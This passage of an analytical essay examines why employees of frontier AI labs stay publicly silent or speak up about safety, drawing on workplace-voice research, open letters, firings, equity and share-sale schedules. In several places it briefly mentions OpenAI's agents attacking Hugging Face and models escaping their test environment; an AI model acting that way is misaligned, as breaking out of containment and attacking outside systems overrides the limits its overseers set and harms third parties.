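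Fear may explain only part of the difference between several signatures and 1,324. No chief executive had made it safe to ask for a prohibition, but people who want tools for slowing down also don't necessarily want one. The letters appeared nine months apart, and OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face shortly before the second.

The number of people who speak publicly can't show how many of their colleagues agree with them. Suppose a lab has 200 safety researchers. If 100 of them want a prohibition and 5 per cent of those say so publicly, outsiders hear from five people. They also hear from five if only 20 want one and a quarter of those say so. But 95 people who want a prohibition stay quiet in the first case, compared with 15 in the second.

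Named employees have occasionally criticized their own company's conduct. The best-known example is from October 2025, when Achiam was OpenAI's head of mission alignment. OpenAI had subpoenaed Encode, a small non-profit that campaigns for AI regulation, and Encode's general counsel complained publicly that a sheriff's deputy had delivered the subpoena to his home. Achiam criticized the company's decision on X, writing that he was possibly risking his whole career and that "this doesn't seem great." He added that OpenAI shouldn't become a frightening power instead of a virtuous one. Nine months later he was still at OpenAI and signed *Pacing the Frontier*, which Encode had helped to organize.

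*Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) reports more staff speaking out by the autumn of 2026. It describes a small group of elite researchers who post freely on X and have repeatedly clashed with company strategy. Some researchers had openly criticized a political group that OpenAI's president was funding. The labs' rules on such posts are mostly loose, and the best researchers are so scarce that they have enormous leverage over their employers. This fits Clark and colleagues' model, since those who speak are the ones the company most needs to keep. Their example may therefore offer little reassurance to an engineer who joined last year.

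Disputes over military contracts have produced collective criticism. Early in 2026 Anthropic quarrelled with the Pentagon, which wanted it to lift restrictions on how the military could use its models. Curi reports that employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed prominent letters at pivotal moments in the companies' dealings with the government. Signing a letter in support of Anthropic's restrictions can be easy for an Anthropic employee, who is defending her employer, but awkward for a Google employee, who is pressing hers to insist on the same restrictions.

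Alex Turner put that sort of pressure on Google DeepMind before he resigned over its own Pentagon deal. NDTV's *OpenAI Has Been Very Bad For The World* (2026) says he reportedly rallied more than 250 employees behind a petition and sent leadership a 25-page alternative proposal. Turner has since given interviews about it. But a colleague who signed the petition and never spoke to a journalist would look silent to most outsiders, even though she had objected in writing to one of her company's biggest decisions.

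Insiders who disclose non-public facts to the public mostly do so anonymously. AIWI, a non-profit that works to protect AI employees who raise concerns, identified 16 cases between March 2025 and February 2026 in which insiders raised safety concerns anonymously through journalists. It also studied six people who made disclosures under their own names, some of them over many years. Only one still works for the company where they raised the concern, and another was legally vindicated but can't find work. An employee who read about these outcomes would probably prefer to be anonymous.

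Anonymous accounts have become quite detailed. In November 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Employees Are Reportedly Clashing With Company Leaders* (Wright, 2026) summarized a report based on interviews with more than two dozen unnamed people familiar with debates inside the two companies. Employees worried that unreleased systems were becoming too powerful ever to release safely, and had begun to suspect that their leaders were too focused on winning the race to care. Some wanted all training of new models to stop, while others were confident that humans would always be able to control the systems. The interviews show that both opinions exist inside the labs, but they can't show how common either is, because the sample was small and included only people who agreed to talk to a reporter.

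The public record also varies by company. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Reporting Culture Whistleblowing Track Record* (2025) describes anonymous xAI employees who were uneasy about supplying recordings of their own faces to train the company's model, Grok. The institute found no public record of whistleblowing, retaliation or leaks at the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Z.ai. That absence is as consistent with staff who see no safe way to raise serious concerns as with staff who have none.

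### Resigned, self-protective and cooperative silence

In *Conceptualizing Employee Silence and Employee Voice as Multidimensional Constructs* (2003), a paper about workplaces in general, Linn Van Dyne, Soon Ang and Isabel Botero distinguished three motives for withholding concerns. Employees may be resigned, believing that nothing they say will make a difference. They may want to protect themselves from the consequences of speaking. Or they may want to help others, for example by guarding a confidence or sparing a colleague, which the paper calls prosocial silence. Van Dyne, Ang and Botero argued that observers are more likely to misjudge employees' motives for silence than for speaking, because silence gives observers so little evidence.

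A resigned researcher has stopped trying to influence her company. She might have objected to three releases, watched the company go ahead each time, and decided to concentrate on her own experiments. The staff in Wright's account who suspect that their leaders don't care could easily end up like this, though those who talked to a reporter evidently hadn't given up yet. Nanda expects little from public statements but isn't resigned, because he expects working inside the company to achieve a good deal.

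Ngo remembers being afraid to speak while he was at OpenAI, which fits the idea that staff stay quiet to protect themselves. OpenAI gave its staff a new reason for caution in the autumn of 2026, when it fired three outspoken safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* reports that the company suspected them of leaking information about its model designs to an outside safety researcher. Its security team asked them to unlock their personal phones and found that some had used disappearing messages. OpenAI says it fired them for breaking clear rules on sensitive information. The three told Huo (2026), in *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, that the company was punishing them for speaking out about safety. They also say they never received a written explanation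 of what they had mishandled.

The three researchers' former colleagues can't easily tell who is right. An employee who criticizes OpenAI but never discusses its designs with outsiders has little to fear if the company is right, but may have a lot to fear if the researchers are. Until she knows, she may avoid subjects that no rule forbids her to discuss. A company can therefore frighten its staff without meaning to, by firing outspoken people for reasons it won't fully explain.

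Most people fear something less dramatic than dismissal. Frances Milliken, Elizabeth Morrison and Patricia Hewlin (2003), in *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence*, interviewed 40 employees in fields such as consulting and financial services. Of these, 34 (85 per cent) recalled at least one occasion when they felt unable to raise an important concern with a boss. The most common reason was fear that others would see them as troublemakers or complainers, and that this would damage relationships they valued. Others feared punishment, thought speaking up would be pointless, or didn't want to get a colleague into trouble.

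Buteau's friend at a lab also feared losing face with colleagues. The 85 per cent figure comes from a small sample and counts people who had kept something from their bosses at least once in their working lives, so it does not show that 85 per cent of lab staff are hiding something. A researcher who had told her boss everything but never spoken to the press would not count as silent in that study.

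Cooperative silence is the most flattering explanation, and the evidence suggests it is sometimes correct. Nanda's concern for other safety researchers' influence, for example, doesn't depend on his own career. A researcher who knows of a security weakness shouldn't describe it on X before the company has fixed it. But a frightened employee can give the same reasons, and may believe them. She could test herself by asking whether she would still keep quiet if nobody could blame her for speaking, or whether she tells trusted friends at other companies more than her concern for colleagues would justify.

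People who often speak up at work may still hold a lot back. In *Distinguishing Voice and Silence at Work*, Elad Sherf, Michael Parke and Sofya Isaakyan (2021) combined the results of earlier studies with new data and found that how much employees speak up is only weakly related to how much they withhold. Speaking up depended more on whether employees thought they could make a difference, while withholding depended more on psychological safety, the belief that they could be candid without suffering for it.

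So a researcher might raise ten problems a month because her managers usually fix them, and still hide the one that would embarrass the chief executive. Her colleague might say nothing because he has no concerns to hide. If the finding carries over to labs, which nobody seems to have tested, the many general warnings on record are poor evidence that staff feel free to criticize their employers. Protection against dismissal might also achieve less than hoped by itself. It would give frightened people less reason to withhold what they know, but they would still need to believe that somebody would act on it before speaking up.

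### Agreement, confidentiality and lack of time

Many employees who seem silent may have no criticism to withhold. They may agree with their company, like the OpenAI employee who felt good about speeding up the technology and opposed a pause. Employees can also believe the technology is dangerous without disagreeing with their company. Nolan cites a 2022 survey by the research group AI Impacts in which the typical machine learning researcher put the chance of human extinction or something similarly severe at 5 per cent. An employee who accepts that figure may be very worried and still think her company is handling the problem about as well as anyone could.

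There is older evidence that many lab workers do have concerns. *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought* (Perrigo, March 2024) describes a US government-commissioned report whose co-author said the level of concern was "difficult to overstate." But worried people are probably more willing than contented ones to talk to investigators, and companies may have since changed the practices that caused concern in early 2024.

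Confidentiality explains silence only on certain subjects. An employee who knows how a new model works may have promised not to reveal it, and she may think the promise is a good one. But that promise doesn't stop her from publicly supporting a law. If she gives confidentiality as her reason for never mentioning AI risk, she probably has another reason too.

Lack of time can keep staff from signing public statements, and Joe Carlsmith is a convincing example. After he announced his move to Anthropic, a reader asked why he hadn't signed the Statement on Superintelligence, given that he had just written that no private company should be able to impose such a risk on everyone. He replied that he supported the right kind of global prohibition but had hesitated over the statement's condition about public support, because he wasn't sure what it should require beyond ordinary democratic decisions.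 He wanted to work this out and write it up but hadn't had the chance, and he said he might still sign. Anyone who checked only the list of signatories would have counted him as silent, although he is one of the frankest people at any lab.

Others have never had an occasion to speak publicly. One person who replied to Bagiński and Buteau, and who may not work at a lab, supported a global ban or pause and had said so many times in conversation, but couldn't remember ever writing it in public. The Anthropic employee who favoured a moratorium regularly said such things inside the company and found little social penalty for it, but didn't expect the same at other labs.

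These explanations matter because each suggests a different way of getting someone to speak.

| Why she says nothing in public | What might change that |
|---|---|
| She thinks nobody would act on it | Seeing managers or legislators act on someone else's warning |
| She fears for her job or reputation | Legal protection, or many colleagues speaking with her |
| She thinks speaking would harm colleagues or the cause | Seeing that managers still listen to safety staff after others have spoken |
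| She agrees with her employer | Nothing, unless she changes her mind |
| What she knows is confidential | A lawful way to tell a regulator |
| She is busy, or nobody has asked | A direct question, or a short letter to sign |

*Pacing the Frontier* would have attracted people for several of these reasons at once. It was short, so busy people could sign it. It revealed no secrets, more than a thousand others had signed, and senior managers clearly didn't mind. Its success therefore can't show which obstacle had kept the signers quiet before. It is also weak evidence about the employees who still haven't criticized a particular release, since the letter did nothing to make such criticism safer.

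### What a survey would have to find out

The obvious way to separate these explanations is to survey staff anonymously, but nobody seems to have published a sound survey of frontier lab employees about speaking up. AIWI has designed one with Coventry University for staff at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta. It covers what concerns they could raise, what stops them, and which channels they know about. AIWI plans to publish a report, but the survey was still open in June 2026.

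The survey's results could overstate or understate how many staff have withheld concerns, depending on who answers. Suppose 200 of a lab's 1,000 employees, or 20 per cent, have withheld a serious concern. If a fifth of those 200 answer, and a twentieth of the other 800, there will be 40 replies from each group, and the survey's figure will be 50 per cent. If nervousness keeps all but four of the 200 from answering, and the other group still sends 40 replies, the figure will be 9 per cent.

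AIWI also has to keep out impostors without identifying anyone. Respondents don't have to name their employer, so the survey includes trivial questions that only an insider could answer. On its website, AIWI promises to collect no metadata, but then says it monitors metadata on how people complete the survey to catch fakes. There may be a harmless explanation, but a cautious employee who noticed the discrepancy might well close the page, and AIWI most needs answers from cautious employees.

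A survey would be more useful if it asked about particular events instead of general attitudes. Researchers could ask employees whether they had a serious concern about a company decision in the past year, whom they told, whom they decided not to tell, and why. They could then ask whether those employees would have raised the concern publicly if their jobs and money had been safe. If most said yes, campaigners would be right to concentrate on protecting them. The public silence would look much less worrying if most said they had already told their managers and were satisfied with the answer.

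## What internal influence and public speech have each changed

A researcher who takes a concern to her managers but not to the press is relying on them to act. Studies, many of them set in restaurants, have examined what managers do with unwelcome advice, and a few well-known episodes show what has happened at the AI labs.

### How managers treat people who object

Managers tend to think less of employees who challenge them. *The Risks and Rewards of Speaking Up* (Burris, 2012) compared challenging voice, which tries to change accepted policies or practices, with supportive voice, which defends them. The first of its three studies, as summarized in the Institute for Public Relations' *Upward Communication*, used data from 281 restaurant managers and their supervisors. People who spoke up supportively got better performance ratings, and people who challenged got worse ones.

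The challengers in the restaurants may really have been worse at their jobs, so in the second study 45 business students and working professionals played the manager and read about an employee who spoke up in one way or the other. They rated the challenger as less loyal, more threatening and a poorer performer, and were less inclined to adopt her ideas. In the third study, 51 teams of four undergraduates planned supplies for a bookstore chain's new music department, and the challengers again got lower ratings and less support. The summary gives the direction of these differences but not their size, so a researcher can't use it to estimate how much influence she would lose.

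Still, the results suggest that being blunt can hurt her even in private. The decision model included a penalty only for speaking publicly. If Burris is right, she is also penalized each time she tells a manager that the company's plan is wrong. Hirschman expected loyal members to be the most likely to protest, but the people who played managers took protest as a sign of disloyalty.

Whether staff who speak up also tend to leave seems to depend on their managers. McClean, Burris and Detert (2013), in *When Does Voice Lead to Exit*, followed 136 restaurants over two periods. They looked at how open the management team was to change, how far managers took part in decisions, and whether they could get resources. Restaurants with more voice had more turnover where any of these was low, and less where it was high. The comparison was between restaurants, so it doesn't show that the people who left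 were the ones who had spoken up, and some may have left after watching a manager ignore somebody else.

A safety researcher's immediate manager may agree with everything she says but have no control over the release date. *Agency to Implement Voice* (Burris et al., 2022) argues that speaking up is more likely to benefit the speaker's own work when the listener has the power to act, and finds that it matters whether the listener is a boss or a peer. Being close to the boss may help less than people hope. Notre Dame's *Concerns often not offered or accepted in close employee manager relationships* quotes a researcher, Hurst, who had expected employees with strong ties to their leaders to raise more challenging messages and get a better hearing, but reported that "neither was true." That counts against a plan to join a lab, befriend the senior people and rely on those friendships to be heard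 at the critical moment. A record of having been right might work better.

It is hard to know how much of this applies to AI labs. AI researchers are much harder to replace than restaurant staff, which should make their managers more tolerant, but their requests may also be less welcome. MacMillan et al. (2020) describe prohibitive voice, the kind that warns of risks, as concerning issues that could harm the organization. A cook who reports a broken freezer saves the restaurant money, whereas a researcher who wants a model held back may be asking the company to lose money to protect strangers.

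Some later work has gone beyond restaurants. NC State's *Why Do Leaders Like Bootlickers* (2025), for example, describes a project that began with 143 professional MBAs from several industries. In *When Voice Matters*, Bashshur and Oc (2015) counted over 1,000 studies of the effects of voice in organizations and warned against assuming that they are generally good. None of this can settle whether a researcher should go public, because most of the field now defines voice as something an employee says to people inside the organization. *Voice Echoes* (Nieberle and Fladerer, 2025) makes an internal audience part of its definition.

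### The threat to leave OpenAI

The clearest case of staff forcing a lab to reverse a decision had little to do with caution. In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman. Within days, more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, which had offered them jobs, unless the directors reinstated him and resigned. Altman returned in less than a week, and most of the directors left.

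Clark and colleagues' model would have predicted this. The staff could get jobs at Microsoft but preferred their old ones with Altman in charge, and the company was worth little without them. Schoppa's point about numbers also applies, because the board could have survived losing any one of them.

The employees made their threat without a full account of the board's reasons. *AI companies are competing for talent with more than pay packages* (Lazzaro, 2024) reports that Helen Toner, one of the directors who had dismissed Altman, publicly explained the decision only six months later. Toner said that Altman hadn't told the board about the release of ChatGPT and had given it inaccurate information about the company's safety processes "on multiple occasions." Two of the replacement directors responded that they had found him highly forthcoming. Whoever is right, the staff used their leverage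 to overrule the only people at OpenAI who could dismiss its chief executive, and one of those people says safety was part of the reason for dismissing him.

Safety-minded staff would find this hard to copy. Suppose a lab has 1,000 employees, 100 of them in safety teams, and 95 of those 100 threaten to leave unless the company delays a model. The chief executive would lose less than a tenth of his staff, and the rest could still build the model. The demand in 2023 was also easy to check, because people could see whether Altman had his job back. If managers promise to be more careful, they can break that promise without anyone being sure that they have.

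### The superalignment team's computing power

Four months before the dismissal, OpenAI had set up a superalignment team to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. It publicly promised the team 20 per cent of the computing power the company had secured by then, to be used over four years. Few safety researchers have had more standing inside a lab than Ilya Sutskever, one of the team's two leaders, who was a co-founder of OpenAI and its chief scientist.

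According to Lazzaro, OpenAI never gave the team the resources it had promised. Sutskever and his co-leader, Jan Leike, resigned in May 2024, and the company disbanded the team less than a year after forming it. Leike said publicly that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products."

A promise over four years is easy to put off. If OpenAI had spread the computing power evenly, the team would have received about a fifth of it after ten months, but the promise didn't require an even spread. Nobody outside could measure what the team was getting, and apparently nobody inside could make the company keep the promise. The team's leaders had used internal voice to persuade OpenAI to commit itself in public, but the commitment didn't get them the computing power.

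Sutskever's conflict with Altman makes this episode harder to interpret, though. As a director, he had voted to dismiss Altman, then signed the letter asking for Altman's return, so he had lost a fight with the chief executive in front of the whole company. The team may have lacked resources partly for that reason. If so, another team with another leader might have done better. The episode is still consistent with the restaurant study, in which speaking up was associated with leaving where managers couldn't get resources.

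Leike soon joined Anthropic, where he could continue his research in a job that Lazzaro thought sounded almost identical to the one he had left at OpenAI. Lazzaro suggested that a company's position on safety was starting to matter in the competition for researchers. If so, Leike's departure may have put more pressure on OpenAI than his arguments had.

### Policies that staff have changed

Objectors at Google had more success in 2018. Thousands of employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage with AI, and some resigned. Google announced that it would not renew the contract and published principles that ruled out building AI for weapons. The letter was addressed to the chief executive, but newspapers soon reported on it, so internal voice, public voice and exit all contributed.

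Google dropped the pledge on weapons in 2025. Alex Turner's petition against Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal reportedly drew far fewer signatures than staff had gathered in 2018, and he eventually resigned. The company may have cared less about a few hundred people than about thousands, or it may have wanted this contract more than it had wanted Maven. The earlier victory lasted less than seven years, so staff who rely on a policy their predecessors won may have to defend it.

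Publicity succeeded more clearly in 2024, when OpenAI backed away from exit agreements that forbade criticism. Former employees and reporters had exposed a specific practice that the company found hard to defend and could end without delaying any product.

Nobody seems to have published a well-documented case of staff argument alone delaying the release of a frontier model. When labs explain why they held a model back, they point to a test result or an incident. They don't say who had to insist on running the test, or who wanted to release the model anyway. The inside influence that Nanda and Shah describe is mostly getting particular teams to adopt safer techniques, which would seldom make the news even if it always worked.

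### After *Pacing the Frontier*

The July 2026 letter is weaker evidence for the effect of public speech than it first appears. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it at once, and by September the heads of several labs were saying that AI development should slow down, but much of this had begun before the letter was published.

Metz and Ghaffary report in *More than 1,100 workers of AI firms calls on US govt* that Anthropic had already argued in June for giving the world a way to slow or temporarily halt dangerous AI work. Altman and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had also called for an international watchdog to vet the most advanced models. The letter gave the companies a chance to repeat positions they already held. Google said the least, telling the reporters only that it was committed to developing AI "safely and securely to benefit society."

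The companies were also endorsing a request addressed to the American government, so OpenAI could support the signers without promising to do anything itself. In its statement, which thezvi reproduces, OpenAI says the world will need to pace AI "at some point in the future," if progress becomes fast enough, and that it hopes to contribute to work led by the government. It doesn't give a date or specify how fast progress would have to be. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who now works at Thinking Machines, went further in the comment he added to *Pacing the Frontier*, saying he would like the labs to start designing the mechanisms voluntarily, before the government got involved.

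Staff signed the letter at the highest rate where their leaders were keenest. thezvi quotes a rough count by Andrew Trask, who divided the number of signers on the evening of publication by the number of employees listed on LinkedIn. About 9.8 per cent of Anthropic's staff had signed, 3.3 per cent of OpenAI's, and 1.9 per cent of Google and Google DeepMind's. Anthropic may hire more worried people, but one would expect the same pattern if the letter mostly recorded agreement between staff and their managers. The letter was not a threat like the one in 2023, when more than nine in ten of OpenAI's employees said they might leave.

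The attack on Hugging Face makes the letter's effect even harder to judge, because OpenAI disclosed it only a week before the letter came out. The attack probably brought in some signatures, and it gave the companies a reason of their own to talk about slowing down. Gold reported for CNN that Altman suggested on the day of the letter that AI development might have to be paced, and that his questions came from the models that had escaped their test environment. thezvi praised the letter warmly, but it was the attack that changed his advice. He would previously have opposed making labs slow down for the sake of it, but after the attack he thought OpenAI in particular might have to halt until it had fixed some severe problems.

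Washington had also started earlier. Hindustan Times' *Inside the White House Tussle to Sway Trump on AI* traces the dispute there to May, when the president's adviser David Sacks persuaded him to scrap an order that would have subjected AI models to an extended government review. Susie Wiles, the chief of staff, and Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, were unhappy. Bessent feared that AI-led cyberattacks could badly disrupt the banks. They got Trump to sign a slimmed-down version, then met other officials almost daily to discuss what else to do.

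The letter was published while this was under way. Financial Express' *Anthropic CEO, tech leaders signal ‘real AI risk’* notes that a deadline in an AI security order Trump signed in June was due to expire on 1 August, four days after publication, and that Altman was already in Washington for meetings. *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors* (Tucker, 2026) reported on 7 August that a new safety process was emerging, with many details still confidential. That work had been going on for weeks, so the letter was at most one influence on it.

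In mid-September, after some chief executives and lawmakers had called for a coordinated slowdown, the president still said that the only AI regulation the country needed was a "strong and smart president." Hindustan Times also reports that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Elon Musk had recently stalled a plan for an industry-funded regulator. According to Gold, Musk had endorsed Hassabis's idea of an international standards body that same summer. People evidently find it much easier to support oversight in general than a specific proposal, which is a reason to give less weight to the companies' supportive statements about the letter.

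Government activity continued through the autumn, but outsiders could not easily follow it. Ashley Gold (2026) reported in *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework* that Democrats were still asking in October to see the administration's framework. In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that the White House had asked officials at the Commerce Department's AI safety centre, which is supposed to be independent, to report to it informally. Even if the July letter strengthened Wiles and Bessent's position in some meeting, outsiders would have no way of knowing.

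The letter still had a smaller but real effect, because staff at each lab could see that more than a thousand people across the industry shared a minimum level of concern. Schulman said he had signed it for that purpose. Coxon, Hubinger and Marks spoke more bluntly six weeks later. The letter may have made this easier, but they had also seen the attack on Hugging Face.

### Why influence is hard to measure

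Counting known successes favours public speech, because outsiders hear about fewer of the victories won internally. Suppose that in one year staff win 20 arguments inside the labs and five through public pressure. If outsiders hear of all five public victories but only two of the private ones, they would conclude that speaking publicly works better, even though arguing inside produced four times as many victories.

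Even the White House dispute is known only because witnesses talked to reporters. Wiles and Bessent had partly succeeded through internal voice, but if no one had talked, the slimmed-down order would have looked like the president's own idea. A researcher who persuades her company to drop a bad decision may likewise find it wise to let the chief executive believe the change was his idea.

This secrecy also protects people who haven't achieved anything. A researcher who says she does a lot of good behind the scenes can't be expected to prove it, and she has a strong motive to believe it, because otherwise she would have to ask why she is still there. Suppose five people argue for a delay, the company agrees, and each thinks she was 40 per cent responsible. Their shares add up to 200 per cent. If the company had already planned to delay because the model wasn't ready, none of them was responsible.

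Researchers meet a similar problem in ordinary workplaces. *Speaking Up vs. Being Heard* compares employees' and managers' views of how much the employees speak up, which may differ. Even when managers listen, it isn't always clear what the employee has achieved. Nieberle and Fladerer complain that scholars use the single term "endorsement" for many different responses by managers. The term can cover both praising a proposal in a meeting and funding it, though only the funding changes anything.

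An adopted policy can also achieve little. One former OpenAI employee has admitted that many of the policies safety people pushed for, including some of his own, were mostly theatre. They helped show that a company was willing to make sacrifices, but did little to make anything safer. An insider who measures her influence by the number of policies she got adopted would be counting those too.

Better evidence would have to come from the people she was trying to persuade. If a manager who had wanted to release a model in May says he waited until July because of her objection, that is stronger evidence than her own account. A lab could let an outside reviewer compare its release plans from before staff objections with what it finally did. The reviewer could publish how often the two differed without revealing technical secrets, so a lab that is proud of listening to its staff would have little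 to lose.

Public successes are easier to see than internal ones, but their causes are no easier to identify. Ngo has argued that years of quiet influence in Washington by people worried about AI achieved little, and that a sudden shift in what it was acceptable to say displaced their approach after ChatGPT appeared. Someone replied that, if so, ChatGPT deserved the credit, because officials had changed their minds after seeing for themselves what the technology did, not because people had bravely spoken out.

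The same critic said that better evidence for Ngo would be a change that followed from one of the open letters of 2023, such as the one-sentence statement on extinction. Even then, the letters might have worked because officials learned from them that many experts were worried, without any cascade of candour. If so, the first large letter would do most of the good, and officials would learn less from each later one.

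### Whether one more insider matters

Nanda has a similar reason for doubting that public statements have much effect. If Geoffrey Hinton's warnings haven't persuaded a legislator, a researcher she has never heard of probably won't either.

Soares answers that an unknown researcher who still works at an AI company would tell an official something different from what Hinton does. Hinton's views are clear, but he left Google in 2023. The officials Soares has talked to had noticed that the people still building the technology never ask anyone to stop them.

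To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a legislator thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that many people inside the labs want governments to halt the race. She also thinks the chance that a dozen respected ones would have said so by now is 60 per cent if many want this and 10 per cent if few do. Since no such dozen has spoken, she should lower her estimate to about 31 per cent. If the dozen then speak, she should raise it to about 86 per cent. Another speech by Hinton needn't change either estimate, because it isn't evidence of what people at the labs want.

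The example works only if she asked herself the question, and Soares's evidence that officials do so is weak. In his essay *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, he says he can't share all the details of the private dinners where he has talked to people about the danger. He reports that readers reacted much more positively than he expected to the blunt book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky, but concedes that this evidence is filtered in some ways. People who liked the book had more reason to say so, and most of the elected officials he approached declined to comment.

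Campaigners could test the claim fairly cheaply. They could show one group of legislators' aides a warning from Hinton, show another group the same warning with a dozen current employees asking for a halt, and compare how seriously each group takes the danger. If the two groups answered alike, Nanda would be right that the extra names add little.

*Pacing the Frontier* was not such a test, because its signers asked for tools and not for anyone to stop them. Events since then have affected both men's arguments. In 2025 Nanda could point out that the labs' chief executives weren't calling for a halt, which made a handful of researchers seem negligible. By September 2026 Amodei, Altman and Musk were all asking for more government oversight. According to Mediafax's *Liderii din domeniul tehnologiei solicită reglementarea inteligenței artificiale*, a Romanian version of an Associated Press report,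 Trump is leading the opposition to them, Vice-President Vance is cautious, and the Speaker of the House is largely deferring to the president.

A president who can disregard three chief executives is unlikely to notice a staff researcher, but members of Congress may be easier to reach. According to the same report, House Democrats are meeting to discuss AI, and Senator Bernie Sanders has invited his colleagues to a briefing with experts. At such meetings, someone may well ask whether the people who build these systems want to be stopped, and Hinton can't answer for them.

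## How equity changes the cost of speaking

A researcher may keep quiet because of what she would lose, even if a legislator's staff would listen to her. In the decision model, her personal loss is K if she speaks while employed and X if she leaves noisily. At OpenAI and Anthropic, equity (shares or similar stakes that staff receive as part of their pay) could make up much of either loss.

### How staff get shares and when they can sell them

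A lab that hires a researcher usually promises her shares, or options to buy shares later at a price fixed now. These vest, or become hers, in instalments, commonly over about four years. If she resigns or is dismissed, she loses whatever hasn't vested and normally keeps the rest, although OpenAI once threatened to take away even vested equity. Many companies also have a "cliff", an initial period in which nothing vests. Coxon left Anthropic two months before the end of his. The Wall Street Journal reported in December 2025 that OpenAI had abolished its six-month cliff so that new employees could take risks without fearing dismissal before any of their equity vested. The same reasoning applies to asking awkward questions about safety, though OpenAI was presumably thinking of bold product ideas.

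Vested shares in a private company are hard to turn into cash because the company largely controls who may sell and when. The Decoder's *Some Anthropic staffers are poised to become millionaires this month* reports that in 2025 Anthropic offered to buy back up to 20 per cent of the shares of current and former staff with at least two years' service, up to $2 million each. The price valued the company at $61.5 billion. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Weighs Shareholder Sales In Mega-IPO, Breaking From SpaceX* reports that such sales at Anthropic eventually came to billions of dollars, though OpenAI's were larger. Reuters reported in October 2025 that current and former OpenAI staff had sold about $6.6 billion of shares in one such sale, at a valuation of $500 billion.

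Anthropic listed on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026 at $83 a share, which valued it at about $1.5 trillion. But its employees still can't sell their shares freely. Mint's *Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday* reports that they could sell 10 per cent on the first day, and can sell another 35 per cent after the company publishes its first quarterly results early in 2027. From then on, most must use trading plans that fix the number of shares, the price and the date in advance. American rules require at least 30 days between making such a plan and selling, and Anthropic makes many employees wait 60.

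The largest release of shares from the lock-up, up to 3 billion, comes after the results for the first quarter of 2027 or 180 days after the prospectus, whichever is earlier, so by about mid-May. That was the schedule in the prospectus before the final pricing, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic Stock Lock-Up Expiry*. Gulf News' *Anthropic falls up to 7% as insider selling fears grow* reports that the seven co-founders can't sell most of their stock for a year.

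Companies usually reserve preset share-selling plans for senior managers, and extending them to other staff is meant to prevent insider trading. A wealth adviser quoted by Mint thought the plans might also let executives talk to staff more openly about sensitive matters, so a researcher might learn more about her company. But they also give her a reason to delay speaking out. Suppose her plan will sell a block of shares in June, and in May she wants to criticize the latest release. If she speaks immediately and the price falls, she may get less for the shares. Waiting until July avoids that risk, but by then she may have another sale planned.

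OpenAI filed confidentially for a listing in June 2026 but said "it may be a while" (Eadicicco and Duffy, 2026, *OpenAI files for IPO*). Its last funding round had valued it at $852 billion. In November, Deutscher (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*, reported a valuation of $1.25 trillion. At the start of December, the company was struggling to complete a round of up to $20 billion at that valuation, according to a Financial Times report relayed in Exame's *OpenAI enfrenta resistência para captar US$ 20 bilhões* (2026). In September it had hoped to raise $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion. It has put off its listing until the first half of 2027, and until then staff who want to sell their shares depend on sales the company arranges.

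### Losing shares and lowering their value

Equity can discourage a researcher from speaking publicly in two ways. The company may dismiss her, and she would then lose her unvested equity. Something she says or supports may also lower the value of all the equity she holds.

Suppose an employee has $4 million in equity, 60 per cent of it unvested, and a public statement would carry a 5 per cent chance of dismissal. She would forfeit $2.4 million if dismissed, so the expected cost of speaking is $120,000. If the statement also lowered the company's value by 0.1 per cent, she would lose only another $4,000. But if the company stopped development and its value fell by 30 per cent, she would lose $1.2 million even if she kept her job. The risk of forfeiture therefore mainly affects whether she speaks publicly, while the value of her holding mainly affects whether she supports stopping development.

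The table applies the same percentages to other invented employees.

| Equity held | Expected forfeiture from speaking | Loss if the statement lowers value by 0.1% | Loss if the company stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| $4 million, none vested | $200,000 | $4,000 | $1.2 million |
| $4 million, 60% unvested | $120,000 | $4,000 | $1.2 million |
| $4 million, all vested | $0 | $4,000 | $1.2 million |
| $1 million, all vested, after selling the rest | $0 | $1,000 | $300,000 |

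Faster vesting would reduce what staff lose by speaking, but not what they lose if the company stops. Selling shares and investing the money elsewhere reduces the second loss. A stock-market listing could therefore free some employees to speak, because they will have enough money by the end of 2027 to ignore both losses. It will do less for people who keep their shares because they expect the price to rise.

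The $1.2 million is also the cost of a stop, and the expected cost of arguing for one depends on how much the argument raises the chance that it happens. If a junior researcher's support raises that chance by 1 percentage point, it costs her $12,000 on average. If a senior evaluator's report raises it by 50 points, he loses $600,000 on average with the same shareholding, and he probably has more shares. The financial pressure is greatest on the few people whose judgment the company would act on, and they may never have considered speaking publicly.

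The effect of one statement on the share price would be hard to detect. Gulf News reports that Anthropic's shares fell by as much as 10 per cent before trading opened on their second day, amid fears of insider selling and a wider fall in technology stocks. That fall would take $400,000 off a $4 million holding, 100 times the cost of the statement in the example. In an article about Coxon's resignation, Nolan reported that the listing might value Anthropic at nearly $2 trillion. The eventual figure was about a quarter lower, but Exame attributes investors' coolness to worries about whether spending on AI will pay off, and nobody could isolate the effect of Coxon's thread.

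### Stock options and whistleblowers

The best evidence that equity discourages speaking comes from research on accounting fraud. *Rank and File Employees and the Discovery of Misreporting* (Call, Kedia and Rajgopal, 2016) studied companies accused of misreporting their finances. Ordinary employees often know about misreporting or could find out, so managers have a reason to keep them content. The accused companies granted these employees more stock options while the alleged misreporting was going on, and those that granted more options were less likely to face allegations from a whistleblower.

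This is consistent with options keeping employees quiet, but the comparison can't prove that they do. When a company's share price is inflated, its managers may find options a convenient way to pay people, whether or not they want employees to stay quiet. Companies that had no whistleblowers may also have differed in other ways, such as hiding their misreporting better.

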